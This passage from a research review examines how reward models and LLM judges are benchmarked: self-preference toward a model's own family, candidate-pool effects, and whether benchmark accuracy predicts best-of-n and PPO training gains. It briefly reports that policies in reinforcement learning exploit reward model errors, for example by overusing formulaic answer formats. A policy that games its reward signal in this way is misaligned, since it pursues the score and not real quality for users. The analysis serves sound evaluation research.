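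The ten models make the same kind of error in different amounts, so they come close to the case in which changing the pool cannot reverse their expected order.

Wen and colleagues trained two sets of reward models that were more varied. The first set varied in size, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the second varied in the amount of training data. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well in the second set, possibly because its reward models were too similar in accuracy. These experiments vary the reward models but not the models that wrote the test responses, so they leave the question of reversals open.

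### Reward models favor their own family

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, and it may score text from that model or related models too highly. Malik and colleagues tested this while building RewardBench 2. They collected responses from eight language models to each of 977 prompts and scored the responses with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen models. Because reward models use different scales, the team converted each one's scores into ranks within each prompt and averaged the ranks for each language model.

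The eight models that wrote the responses were not equally good, but every reward model ranked the same responses. So if the reward models built on Qwen rank Qwen's responses higher than the others do, the quality of the responses cannot be the reason. Malik and colleagues found a slight but statistically significant preference of this kind in all three groups.

Training data had a similar effect. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference dataset, which includes responses from a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on another dataset did. The preference for the base model's family remained when the team compared only reward models with the same training data.

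Even a slight preference for one model family can change a reward model's measured accuracy if that family writes most of the better or worse responses. For example, suppose a reward model has a noise spread of 1, the true qualities of the responses in each pair differ by 1, and the model adds 0.3 to the score of any response from its own family.

| Author of the two responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
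| Both from its own family, or neither | 76.0% |
| Only the better response from its own family | 82.1% |
| Only the worse response from its own family | 69.0% |

A second reward model with the same noise but no family preference would score 76.0 percent in every row. It would score 6 points lower than the first if the first model's family wrote all the better responses, and 7 points higher if that family wrote all the worse ones. If the family wrote better and worse responses equally often, the two reward models would score almost the same. When one model writes all the candidates, the bonus applies to both responses or to neither, so it cancels out.

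Malik and colleagues responded by using many models to write the candidates, from five for precise instruction following to twelve for safety. The mix is still uneven, with Llama models and the Tulu models built on them making up half of the eight used in the Focus domain. Four of the 21 leading reward models on the benchmark are built on Gemma, but Gemma wrote no candidates in the five domains where the models are listed, so a preference for Gemma's text could not help or hurt those four there.

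### Same-author pools in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues also tried several ways of building the factuality domain. Reward models rejected ordinary mistakes less reliably than subtle errors that models had been told to make. Using only ordinary mistakes would have left too few prompts, so the final set includes both kinds.

Malik and colleagues then compared sets that mixed responses from different models at random with sets in which one model wrote all four responses to a prompt. Neither kind of set was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the two kinds had a Pearson correlation above 0.85. The team concluded that neither kind would unfairly favor particular reward models, and chose the mixed sets for consistency with most of the other domains.

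At a correlation of 0.85, if the scores are roughly normally distributed, two reward models chosen at random would swap places between the versions about 18 percent of the time. Some of those swaps would come from sampling error in the scores. Swaps should be more common among the leading reward models, whose scores are close together, than between strong and weak ones. The result is therefore good evidence that mixing authors did not reorder the overall ranking, but weaker evidence about the order of any two models with close scores.

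For precise instruction following, the team considered it unacceptable to mix responses from different models. Each prompt in this domain includes a constraint, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence, and a mixed pool could include both a poor response that follows the constraint and a good one that doesn't. A reward model's score would then depend partly on how it weighs general quality against the constraint.

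Taking all four responses from one model keeps their general quality roughly equal, so they differ mainly in whether they follow the constraint. Malik and colleagues also removed constraints that damage the answer, such as making each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet. They then checked by hand that following the constraint had not made the correct response worse in other ways.

Each of the 21 leading reward models and judges gets its lowest score in this domain. This may be partly because one model writes every response, so general quality gives them little help. The constraints themselves may also be hard to check.

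Mixing responses from different models does little harm in factuality, where the label measures accuracy and the better model usually wrote the accurate response. It can do more harm in instruction following, where the label measures whether a response followed the constraint, because the better model may have written the response that ignored it.

### Self-preference in judges

A judge may choose its own response because it is biased or because the response is better. Studies of self-preference use different baselines to separate these explanations, and their results depend heavily on the baseline.

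*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares each judge with the combined verdict of three strong models from other families. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its own responses against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it gave itself 52.3 percent of the wins. The combined verdict gave Qwen 54.5 percent, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated itself. A comparison with the Llama model's verdict alone, which gave Qwen 50.0 percent, could have suggested that Qwen was biased in its own favor.

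Small judges appeared far more biased toward their own responses, but much of the difference could come from poor judging. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct gave itself 41.7 percentage points more wins than the combined verdict did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. If a very weak model deserves 5 percent of the wins but picks winners at random when judging, it will give itself about 50 percent, an apparent bias of 45 points even though it has no preference for its own text.

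Style seems to account for some of the preference. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both sides' responses in one style, Llama-3.1-8B's measured bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But the rewriting may also have made the responses more equal in quality, which would reduce the apparent bias of a judge that was guessing.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, try to remove quality differences between the candidates. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and two other models scored the answers from 0 to 10. Each of the twenty then compared its own answers with other models' answers that scored within 0.25 points. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer both times, minus how often it picks a designated answer both times when two other models wrote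 the pair.

Eight judges had a positive bias by this measure, nine had a negative one, and three were near zero. The extremes were LongCat-Flash-Chat at +0.307 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at −0.229. Judges therefore don't all favor themselves, but the individual figures are hard to interpret for two reasons:

- The baseline does not show how other judges treat the same answers. If most judges like LongCat's style more than the two scoring models do, LongCat will appear to favor itself even if it judges exactly as the others do. A judge whose answers are widely unpopular will appear modest.
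- A judge that mostly follows presentation order cannot show much bias. Llama-3.2-3B had a bias of −0.001, but its baseline rate was only 0.007, which implies that it chose the same answer in both orders for about 1.4 percent of the pairs from other models.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) uses other judges as the baseline, much as Malik and colleagues did for reward models. Suppose model A's text wins 80 percent of comparisons when A is the judge and 70 percent when B is. Model B's text wins 60 percent when A is the judge and 50 percent when B is. A prefers its own text to B's, but B also prefers A's text. The two cases in which a model judges its own text (80 and 50) average 65 percent, and so do the other two (70 and 60), so neither model gives its own text an extra advantage.

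Żatuchin applied this comparison to published data in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. Across 21,828 choices, the extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95 percent interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test had a 97 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points, so a large effect is unlikely. But all five models shared a preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, each choosing them over human ones at least 77 percent of the time, while people did so 36 percent of the time.

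The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of them chose between two model-written texts, which is what judges do in most evaluations. Żatuchin also discloses a business interest in whether models share the same taste.

Newer studies have found that judges can favor responses from their wider model family. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. In nine of twelve combinations of a judge and a model from its family, the judge favored that model's responses by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The largest effect was GPT-5's preference for GPT-4 responses. But GPT-4o-mini favored its own responses by 10.0 points while disfavoring GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavored its own. The average effect was 5.7 points for overall quality and 1.7 for safety, where annotators called most pairs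 a tie.

Żatuchin lists other studies from 2026 with same-family effects of roughly 3 to 12 points. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, also found modest leniency toward responses from the judge's own model family in 7,489 verdicts by Claude, Gemini and GPT models. Adjusting for this leniency did not substantially change the comparison of the models that wrote the responses.

The evidence supports a modest family preference that varies between judges and is sometimes negative, so there is little reason to assume that any particular judge favors its own text. An effect of 5 to 10 points is unlikely to reverse the ranking of a strong model and a weak one, but it could decide a close comparison. It could also change the ranking of the judges if one family wrote most of the better responses in the pool.

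### Agreement after the policy changes

Optimizing a policy also changes which model writes the candidates, because the trained policy produces different responses from the original. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether reward models that perform similarly on responses like those in their training data still agree on an optimized policy's responses.

The researchers pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times from scratch with different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, again varying the seed, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For one model size on a summarization task, their accuracy averaged 69.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

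Two equally accurate reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time, on both summarization and dialogue. Each reward model also scored its own picks higher than the other reward models did.

Selection alone would produce some of that gap, even with no change in the policy. The best of 16 draws scores 1.77 standard deviations above average on the reward model that picked it. If a second reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the first's, the same response will score only 1.41 standard deviations above average on the second. The more informative result is that reward models with the same pretraining seed as the selector rated its picks higher than those with a different seed did. Models that share a pretraining seed evidently have more errors in common than models that differ only in that seed.

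Eisenstein and colleagues then measured how much reward models agreed during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 training steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and computed the Spearman correlation between the reward models' rankings. The average correlation fell as training continued, most sharply when the penalty for moving away from the original policy was weak. It was also lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds than between those with the same seed.

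Two changes could cause this fall. The policy may produce unfamiliar text on which the reward models make larger and less similar errors, which is how Eisenstein and colleagues interpret it. Or training may make the five summaries more alike in quality. In the noise model with a shared error, a narrower quality spread lowers agreement even if the errors stay the same size. It would also make agreement depend more on shared errors, which fits the lower correlation between reward models with different seeds. A rank correlation alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

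Later work supports the idea that a reward model goes out of date as the policy changes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that reward models were much less accurate on the policy's own responses than on the kind of responses they were trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tests a remedy, which is to retrain the reward model at intervals during reinforcement learning and give more weight to training responses that the current policy is now more likely to write. This significantly improved results on summarization and chat. The method requires the probability that the original policy would write each training response, so it does not directly apply to datasets with responses from unknown sources. The improvement is only indirect evidence about agreement between reward models, because it was measured in the trained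 policy and not in how similarly two reward models rank its responses.

If reward models make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of five reward models worked better than single ones, and worked best when the five had different pretraining seeds. But the policies still exploited errors that the whole group shared. For example, dialogue policies overused formulaic answer formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this limit mathematically. As a group grows, the policy trained on it approaches the one that is best for the group's average reward, and any bias in that average remains.

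Judges from different developers also share errors. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their five best judges agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.46) more than with human annotators (0.28). When one of the five was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent over all comparisons. Only one annotator labeled each comparison, so some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels.

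Judges from the same model family agreed with each other about as much as judges from different families, with an average kappa of 0.30 versus 0.29. The closely related Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B were an exception, with a kappa of 0.64. Choosing judges from different developers may therefore do less than expected to make their errors independent. A majority vote of the top five judges was no better than the best single judge.

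## Whether benchmark rankings predict results in use

Developers use benchmark rankings to choose a reward model for best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. To check whether a ranking helps with that choice, researchers apply several reward models to one of these tasks and correlate the results with the benchmark scores. The correlation depends on the benchmark's candidate responses, which reward models the researchers compare, and which policy they train.

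### Best-of-16 selection with 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak policy, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven test suites covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The average quality of a reward model's selections had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, the reward model with the higher benchmark score would also select better responses on average in 84 percent of randomly chosen pairs of reward models.

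Of the benchmark's six domains, Factuality correlated most strongly with the overall results. The Math domain predicted results on mathematics and coding tasks well. Focus and Ties correlated less strongly, probably because none of the seven test suites measures the skills those two domains cover.

The 0.87 figure applies to this policy's responses. With the stronger policies that the team tried and rejected, a reward model's results on one test suite did not correlate with its results on another, so no single benchmark score could have predicted its results on every suite.

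The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, which raises the correlation. By Thorndike's formula for range restriction, the correlation would be 0.66 in a group with half the spread in benchmark scores and 0.40 in a group with a quarter of the spread. At 0.40, the higher-scoring of two reward models would be the better one 63 percent of the time. A developer choosing among the top ten is closer to that situation than to the full range.

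### Seventeen reward models in PPO

Malik and colleagues also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, using 17 different reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. The table gives the range of scores in each group.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with training data that matched the PPO prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
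| Two built on Tulu, trained only on the Skywork preference data | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three built on Tulu, trained on flipped labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

In the first group, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made little difference to PPO results. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score gave a slightly better result (60.2) than the one with the highest (59.8). The results may differ so little partly because the team took the best checkpoint over several hyperparameter settings for each reward model, which would hide any decline late in training.

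The three reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but the policies trained with them barely improved. The base model seems to be the reason. Two of the three used the same training data, learning rate and number of epochs as a Tulu-based reward model, but their policies scored 54.5 and 55.8, compared with 60.4 for the policy trained with the Tulu-based model. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the original policy did not eliminate the difference. Training the reward model only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, also hurt the policy, but less.

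Malik and colleagues call the Llama-based and Skywork-only reward models "off-policy" because of where the reward models came from. The term usually refers to responses written by a model other than the policy. All 17 reward models scored the same RewardBench 2 responses, so a mismatch between the benchmark's candidate pool and the policy cannot explain why some did worse in PPO than others with similar scores. The Llama-based reward models were also better than any others in the table at choosing among the best-of-16 responses, which came from the policy itself. The problem arose during PPO training, but the experiments do not show what caused it.

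### The reward models compared are also a pool

The correlation between benchmark scores and results changes drastically when some of the 17 reward models are left out. The table gives Pearson correlations calculated from the published scores.

| Reward models included | Number | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Without the lowest scorer | 16 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Without all three trained on flipped labels | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
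| Only the nine that match the policy | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |
| The eight highest scorers of those nine | 8 | 0.35 | −0.22 |

One reward model accounts for most of the positive correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results. It scored 6.1 on a benchmark where random scoring earns about 25, so it usually preferred bad responses. Using it for PPO lowered the policy's average score from 54.1 to 38.0, and no developer would consider using such a model. Excluding the three reward models trained on flipped labels makes the correlation negative and equally strong.

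The 14 remaining reward models form two clusters. The five with mismatched origins have high scores and poor PPO results, and the other nine have lower scores and good results. Within the nine, the correlation is weak. The −0.72 correlation therefore does not mean that high benchmark scores are harmful.

Even the correlation with best-of-16 results, which is 0.71 across all nine reward models, falls to 0.35 without the model that scores lowest on both measures. With only eight models left, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.85, so the benchmark could be anywhere from useless to excellent at telling them apart.

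Outlying translation systems inflated some of the correlations in *Tangled up in BLEU* in the same way. A study of reward models can avoid the problem by comparing only models that a developer might choose, but it then needs many more of them to estimate the correlation precisely.

Agreement between benchmarks also depends on which reward models are included. Across all 17, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy on the human votes in PPE. The correlation falls to 0.46 without the three trained on flipped labels and to −0.16 among the eight. RewardBench 2 and the original RewardBench have a correlation of 0.97 both across all 17 and among the eight. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly over a wide range of reward models because they agree about which ones are terrible, even if they disagree about which good one is best.

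PPE's own correlation with PPO results is just as fragile. When the three flipped-label reward models are left out, the correlation falls from 0.89 to −0.29 for accuracy on human votes, and from 0.78 to −0.72 for accuracy on PPE's correctness half.

### Reward variance

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that orders every pair correctly always makes the best selection. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences. Consider a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each response. With exact gradients and no penalty for moving away from the original policy, training changes the logit of response y at the rate

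π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y, r(y) is its score, and V is the average score of the policy's responses. If all the responses the policy is likely to write score close to V, training hardly changes anything, even when the small differences between them are in the right order.

Razin and colleagues measure these differences with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn responses. They prove that raising the average reward by a given amount takes time at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by eight doubles this lower bound.

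Suppose a policy writes response A half the time, B half the time and C almost never, and A is better than B, which is better than C. One reward model scores them 1, 0 and −1. Another scores them 0.1, 0 and −1. Both order every pair correctly and cover a similar range of scores. But for this policy the reward variance is 0.25 under the first model and 0.0025 under the second, so the lower bound on training time is 4.6 times as high for the second. Both models would get the same score on an accuracy benchmark, whichever of these responses are in its pool.

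This advantage depends on the policy. If a policy produced B and C half the time each, both reward models would have a variance of 0.25. With other scores, the advantage can reverse. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can be much better than another for one policy and much worse for a different one. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score cannot rank such a pair correctly for both policies.

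The team tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models. Five came from training data with different shares of on-policy pairs. The sixth was an artificial one that ranked responses in the same order as the true reward but gave them scores that were closer together. Another reward model supplied the true reward. All the reward models used a common scale, because multiplying the scores by a constant c would multiply their variance by c² without making the scores more informative.

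| Property of the reward model | Pearson correlation with the gain in true reward after one epoch |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and both accuracies combined | 0.94 |

The negative correlations for accuracy are due in large part to the artificial reward model, which was perfectly accurate but trained the policy slowly. The published rank correlations are enough to reconstruct the order of all six reward models by gain in true reward. Among the five ordinary ones, accuracy on the policy's own responses has a Spearman correlation of 0.6 with that gain, compared with 0.2 when the artificial one is included. For accuracy on UltraFeedback, the correlation is −0.3 without the artificial one and −0.54 with it. The artificial reward model proves that accuracy is not sufficient,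 but including it makes accuracy look less useful than it was among the ordinary ones.

High variance is not sufficient either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise as much. Variance affects how fast the policy changes during training, and accuracy affects whether those changes raise the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levels off and may fall as the policy exploits the reward model's errors.

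### Errors that do no harm

The formula for the rate of change also implies that some ranking errors hardly matter. If a reward model ranks a bad response above a good one but both score below V, training generally makes both less likely.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, use this idea to modify pairwise accuracy. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and one or more rejected responses, their harm-aware accuracy counts the reward model as correct when

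highest score of any rejected response < max( r(x, y⁺), V(x) )

and averages over prompts. They estimate V(x) from ten responses that the policy writes to the prompt. Ordinary accuracy has the same formula without V(x).

Suppose the policy's responses to a prompt have an average score of 1.0. If the preferred response scores 0.2 and the rejected one scores 0.6, the pair counts as an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If the rejected response scores 1.4 instead, the pair also counts as an error under harm-aware accuracy, because training would make a bad response more likely.

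Some reward model errors can speed up training. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 5 percent of the time, a mediocre one 50 percent of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is 0. The logit of the excellent response rises at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and that of the mediocre one at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, eight times as fast. The policy soon almost always writes the mediocre response, and this can last a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average drops to −0.9, the excellent response's logit rises at 0.095, and the mediocre one's falls. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily large if the excellent response is rare enough at the start.

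Harm-aware accuracy depends on how the pool compares with the policy's own responses. If every rejected response in the pool scores below the policy's average, V(x), every reward model gets 100 percent. If the policy is much weaker than the models that wrote the pool, V(x) is low and the correction rarely applies. This happened with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without instruction training. With this policy, harm-aware accuracy was identical to ordinary accuracy for ten of the 13 reward models tested and at most 0.4 points higher for the other three.

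### Thirteen reward models and four policies

Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 public reward models, using prompts from UltraFeedback. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true reward and relabeled every test pair, so differences between human labelers could not affect the comparison. Shang and colleagues measured the 13 reward models' accuracy on UltraFeedback responses to the training prompts and on RewardBench 2 without its Ties domain.

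The table gives Spearman correlations between each measure and the gain in true reward, calculated from the published results.

| Policy | Accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | −0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

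No correlation reaches 0.4. With 13 reward models, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so for any one policy, most of the differences between columns could be due to chance. Only the −0.89 is clearly different from zero. But RewardBench 2 has the lowest correlation for all four policies, and the correlation for harm-aware accuracy is never lower than that for ordinary accuracy.

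Relying on the benchmark would have moderately reduced a developer's gains. Compared with the best reward model for each policy, the one with the highest RewardBench 2 accuracy would have gained 28 percent less for the larger Llama, 24 percent less for the smaller Llama, 25 percent less for OLMo and 6 percent less for Qwen. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy on the training prompts would have found the best reward model for both Llama policies, but would have gained 22 percent less than the best for OLMo and 3 percent less for Qwen.

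The results for one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, show how much the policy matters. Of the 13 reward models, it produced the largest gain for OLMo, but it was the only one that lowered the true reward for the smaller Llama and for Qwen, and it did so by a wide margin. A GPT-4 judge confirmed ArmoRM's result for the smaller Llama, preferring the new responses to the original ones only 0.9 percent of the time. InternLM2-1.8B's accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8 percent in every case. The order of the 13 reward models by gain for OLMo has a Spearman correlation of only about 0.25 with their order for the smaller Llama, so a benchmark that predicted one order perfectly would predict the other poorly.

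Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to pairs the policy was likely to write. They multiplied each pair's contribution by the probabilities of its responses under the policy, using the geometric mean over tokens so that long responses did not get vanishingly small weights. This did not consistently help, and they conclude that unlikely responses are probably not the main reason accuracy predicts so little.

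Averaging over tokens weakens this test, because it removes most of the difference between likely and unlikely responses. If two responses of 200 tokens have average token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the first is more than 10¹⁹ times as likely as the second but gets only 1.25 times the weight. The reweighted pool therefore stays close to the original. Sampling new responses from the policy would better test whether off-policy pools are the cause.

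### Changing the prompts or the responses

Shang and colleagues attribute the poor predictions from RewardBench 2 to its prompts, which differ from the training prompts. But RewardBench 2 also differs from the UltraFeedback data in the models that wrote the responses, the gaps in quality between responses, and the number of responses per prompt (four instead of two). Any of these could have reduced the correlation. The UltraFeedback responses did not come from the trained policies either, so neither column of accuracies was measured with on-policy responses.

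Razin and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and changed only the responses. The table shows all five of their ordinary reward models, including the two described earlier that trained on only one kind of response.

| Share of on-policy pairs in the reward model's training data | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
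| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The two columns rank the reward models in nearly opposite orders, with a Spearman correlation of −0.9. Changing only the responses can therefore almost reverse a ranking. This is an extreme case, because the team built the reward models to differ in their familiarity with each kind of response. Public reward models differ in many other ways, and the same change might affect their order much less.

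The middle rows suggest that mixing the two kinds of training pairs is a compromise. Replacing half of the on-policy pairs with UltraFeedback pairs lowered accuracy on the policy's responses by 2 points and raised it on the other responses by almost 13. The reward model trained on this mix also produced the largest gain in true reward after one epoch, although it ranked third in accuracy on the policy's responses and second on UltraFeedback.

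No study described here tests the same reward models on old and new prompts, each with both old and new responses. Until someone does, the low correlations for RewardBench 2 are good evidence that a general benchmark can fail to predict training results, but poor evidence about which part of the benchmark causes the failure.

### Similar accuracy, different training results

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two judges that write out their reasons before choosing a response. The judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. Each was then used to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its results on other tests collapsed when it was trained with RRM-32B, even though the reward rose just as steadily.

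The judges differed in their reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro compared the reasons for each correct verdict with a reference explanation. On RewardBench 2, it rejected the reasons for 36.7 percent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20.1 percent of Qwen3-14B's. A judge might, for example, correctly choose the more sympathetic response, but because it uses bullet points. That judge does well on a pool where the better responses also have bullet points, but a policy trained on its verdicts can learn only to add bullet points.

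Lai and colleagues then correlated benchmark results with the average performance of the trained policies. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy and 0.92 to 0.96 for the F-Score, their name for the share of verdicts that were correct for acceptable reasons. The comparison covers only about seven judges. The team trained four of them, and two of those used the method that the paper proposes.

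RRM-32B again has a large influence on the correlations. The next table compares the published correlations with those calculated from the paper's results for the other six judges.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | F-Score, published | F-Score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
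| PPE human votes | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

A single bad judge, RRM-32B, makes accuracy appear far less useful here, whereas a single bad reward model made the benchmark appear far more useful in the PPO experiments. Unlike that reward model, RRM-32B is one that a developer might really have chosen, since its accuracy was as good as the other judges'. Excluding it would therefore hide the kind of failure that an evaluation should catch, as the F-Score did. But the evidence that accuracy has little predictive value in general comes mostly from this one case.

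Lai and colleagues point out that PPE's developers checked their benchmark against results from direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than PPO. DPO trains a policy on a fixed set of response pairs. The policy does not generate new responses for the reward model to score, so it has less opportunity to find and exploit the reward model's errors. A benchmark that predicts DPO results well might therefore still predict PPO results badly.

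Testing only a few reward models can also make weak results look convincing. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a benchmark of responses that are similar in general quality but differ in whether they suit a particular user. They report that its scores "strongly" correlate with results in use. Across six reward models, Spearman's rho was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. If the six models were ranked at random, rho would be at least 0.37 about one time in four.

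Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by noting that each accuracy rests on about 1,000 pairs per domain and has a margin of error of about 3 points. The six accuracies are therefore fairly precise, but the sample is still only six reward models. The benchmark did better than two earlier personalized ones, whose correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14, but with so few models that difference could also be due to chance.

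### Which measure of success

All these correlations depend on how the researchers measure results, and different measures can favor different reward models. Shang and colleagues repeated the training of the smaller Llama with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B instead of ArmoRM as the source of true reward. The five largest gains came from smaller or related reward models in the same Skywork series. With ArmoRM, the four largest gains had all come from reward models outside the series. Results varied a lot between random seeds in the Skywork runs, so the order within the top group is uncertain, but the pattern resembles the family preferences found in judges. If the same reward model is used to label a benchmark and validate it, the benchmark may partly measure how closely other reward models resemble that one.

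The ranking of the reward models also changes when a judge replaces the true reward. For the larger Llama, GPT-4 compared each trained policy's responses with those of the original policy. The resulting win rates have a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with the gains measured by ArmoRM. The policy trained with RM-Gemma-2B had the highest win rate, 76.9 percent, although RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy of the 13 reward models on the training prompts. The policy trained with OffsetBias, the most accurate reward model on those prompts, had the lowest win rate, 64.6 percent. Each win rate comes from a single training run, so some of the disagreement is noise.

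Win rates also depend on the baseline that the judge compares each policy with. In the earlier example with responses a, b and c, raters prefer b to c 64 percent of the time and a to c 45 percent of the time. If a, b and c were language models and c were the baseline, b would rank well above a, even though a beats b in 64 percent of direct comparisons. A single baseline is in effect a pool with one opponent, and when preferences form a cycle like this one, changing the baseline can change the ranking.

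Even without a cycle, a baseline that is too weak or too strong makes policies hard to separate. In the Bradley-Terry model, two policies whose rewards are 1 unit apart have win rates of 62 and 38 percent against a baseline halfway between them. Against a baseline 4 units below the weaker one, they win 99.3 and 98.2 percent of the time. Their order is the same, but a test with a few hundred prompts could easily miss a difference of 1.1 percentage points.

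## How the pool shapes preference datasets and the models trained on them

Developers also build training data from candidate pools. They sample responses, score or label them, and keep some as preference pairs for training a reward model or a policy. The choices that change an evaluation therefore also change what the trained model learns.

### From a pool to a set of pairs

The responses in UltraFeedback were written by models of different sizes and families under varied instructions, and GPT-4 supplied the preference labels (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *InCo-DPO*). The two responses in a pair often come from different models, so they can differ in style as well as quality.

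A common newer recipe keeps UltraFeedback's prompts but replaces its responses with the policy's own. The policy generates about five responses to each prompt, often at a temperature of 0.8, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. The developer then trains the policy on these pairs with DPO, without needing new human labels.

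A hybrid recipe adds one response from a stronger model to four from the policy. This raises the quality of the chosen responses, but it also makes the label easier to predict from which model wrote the response. Suppose scores are normally distributed and the stronger model's responses average one standard deviation higher. Its response then scores highest on about half the prompts, compared with a fifth if the two models were equal. With a lead of two standard deviations, it scores highest on 79 percent. The policy could then lower its training loss partly by imitating the stronger model's style.

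When people supply the labels, developers usually discard the closest pairs. HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings and preferences, has 8,677 training pairs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski dropped 1,911 as ties and another 99 to keep test prompts out of the training data. In 16 percent of the remaining pairs, the two responses had the same helpfulness rating, and in 2 percent the preferred response had the lower rating. So even after the ties are removed, the labels of some pairs depend on whether they come from the ratings or the preferences.

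### Which two responses to pair

The best and worst responses in a larger pool are usually further apart in quality, so pairing them should give a clearer training signal. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (*Finding the Sweet Spot*, 2025) tested this with four policies, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with the base versions first fine-tuned on chat data. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and used DPO to train each policy on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt.

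The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Larger pools did not produce consistent gains. The instruction-tuned Llama got worse as the pool grew, and the instruction-tuned Mistral improved slightly and then declined.

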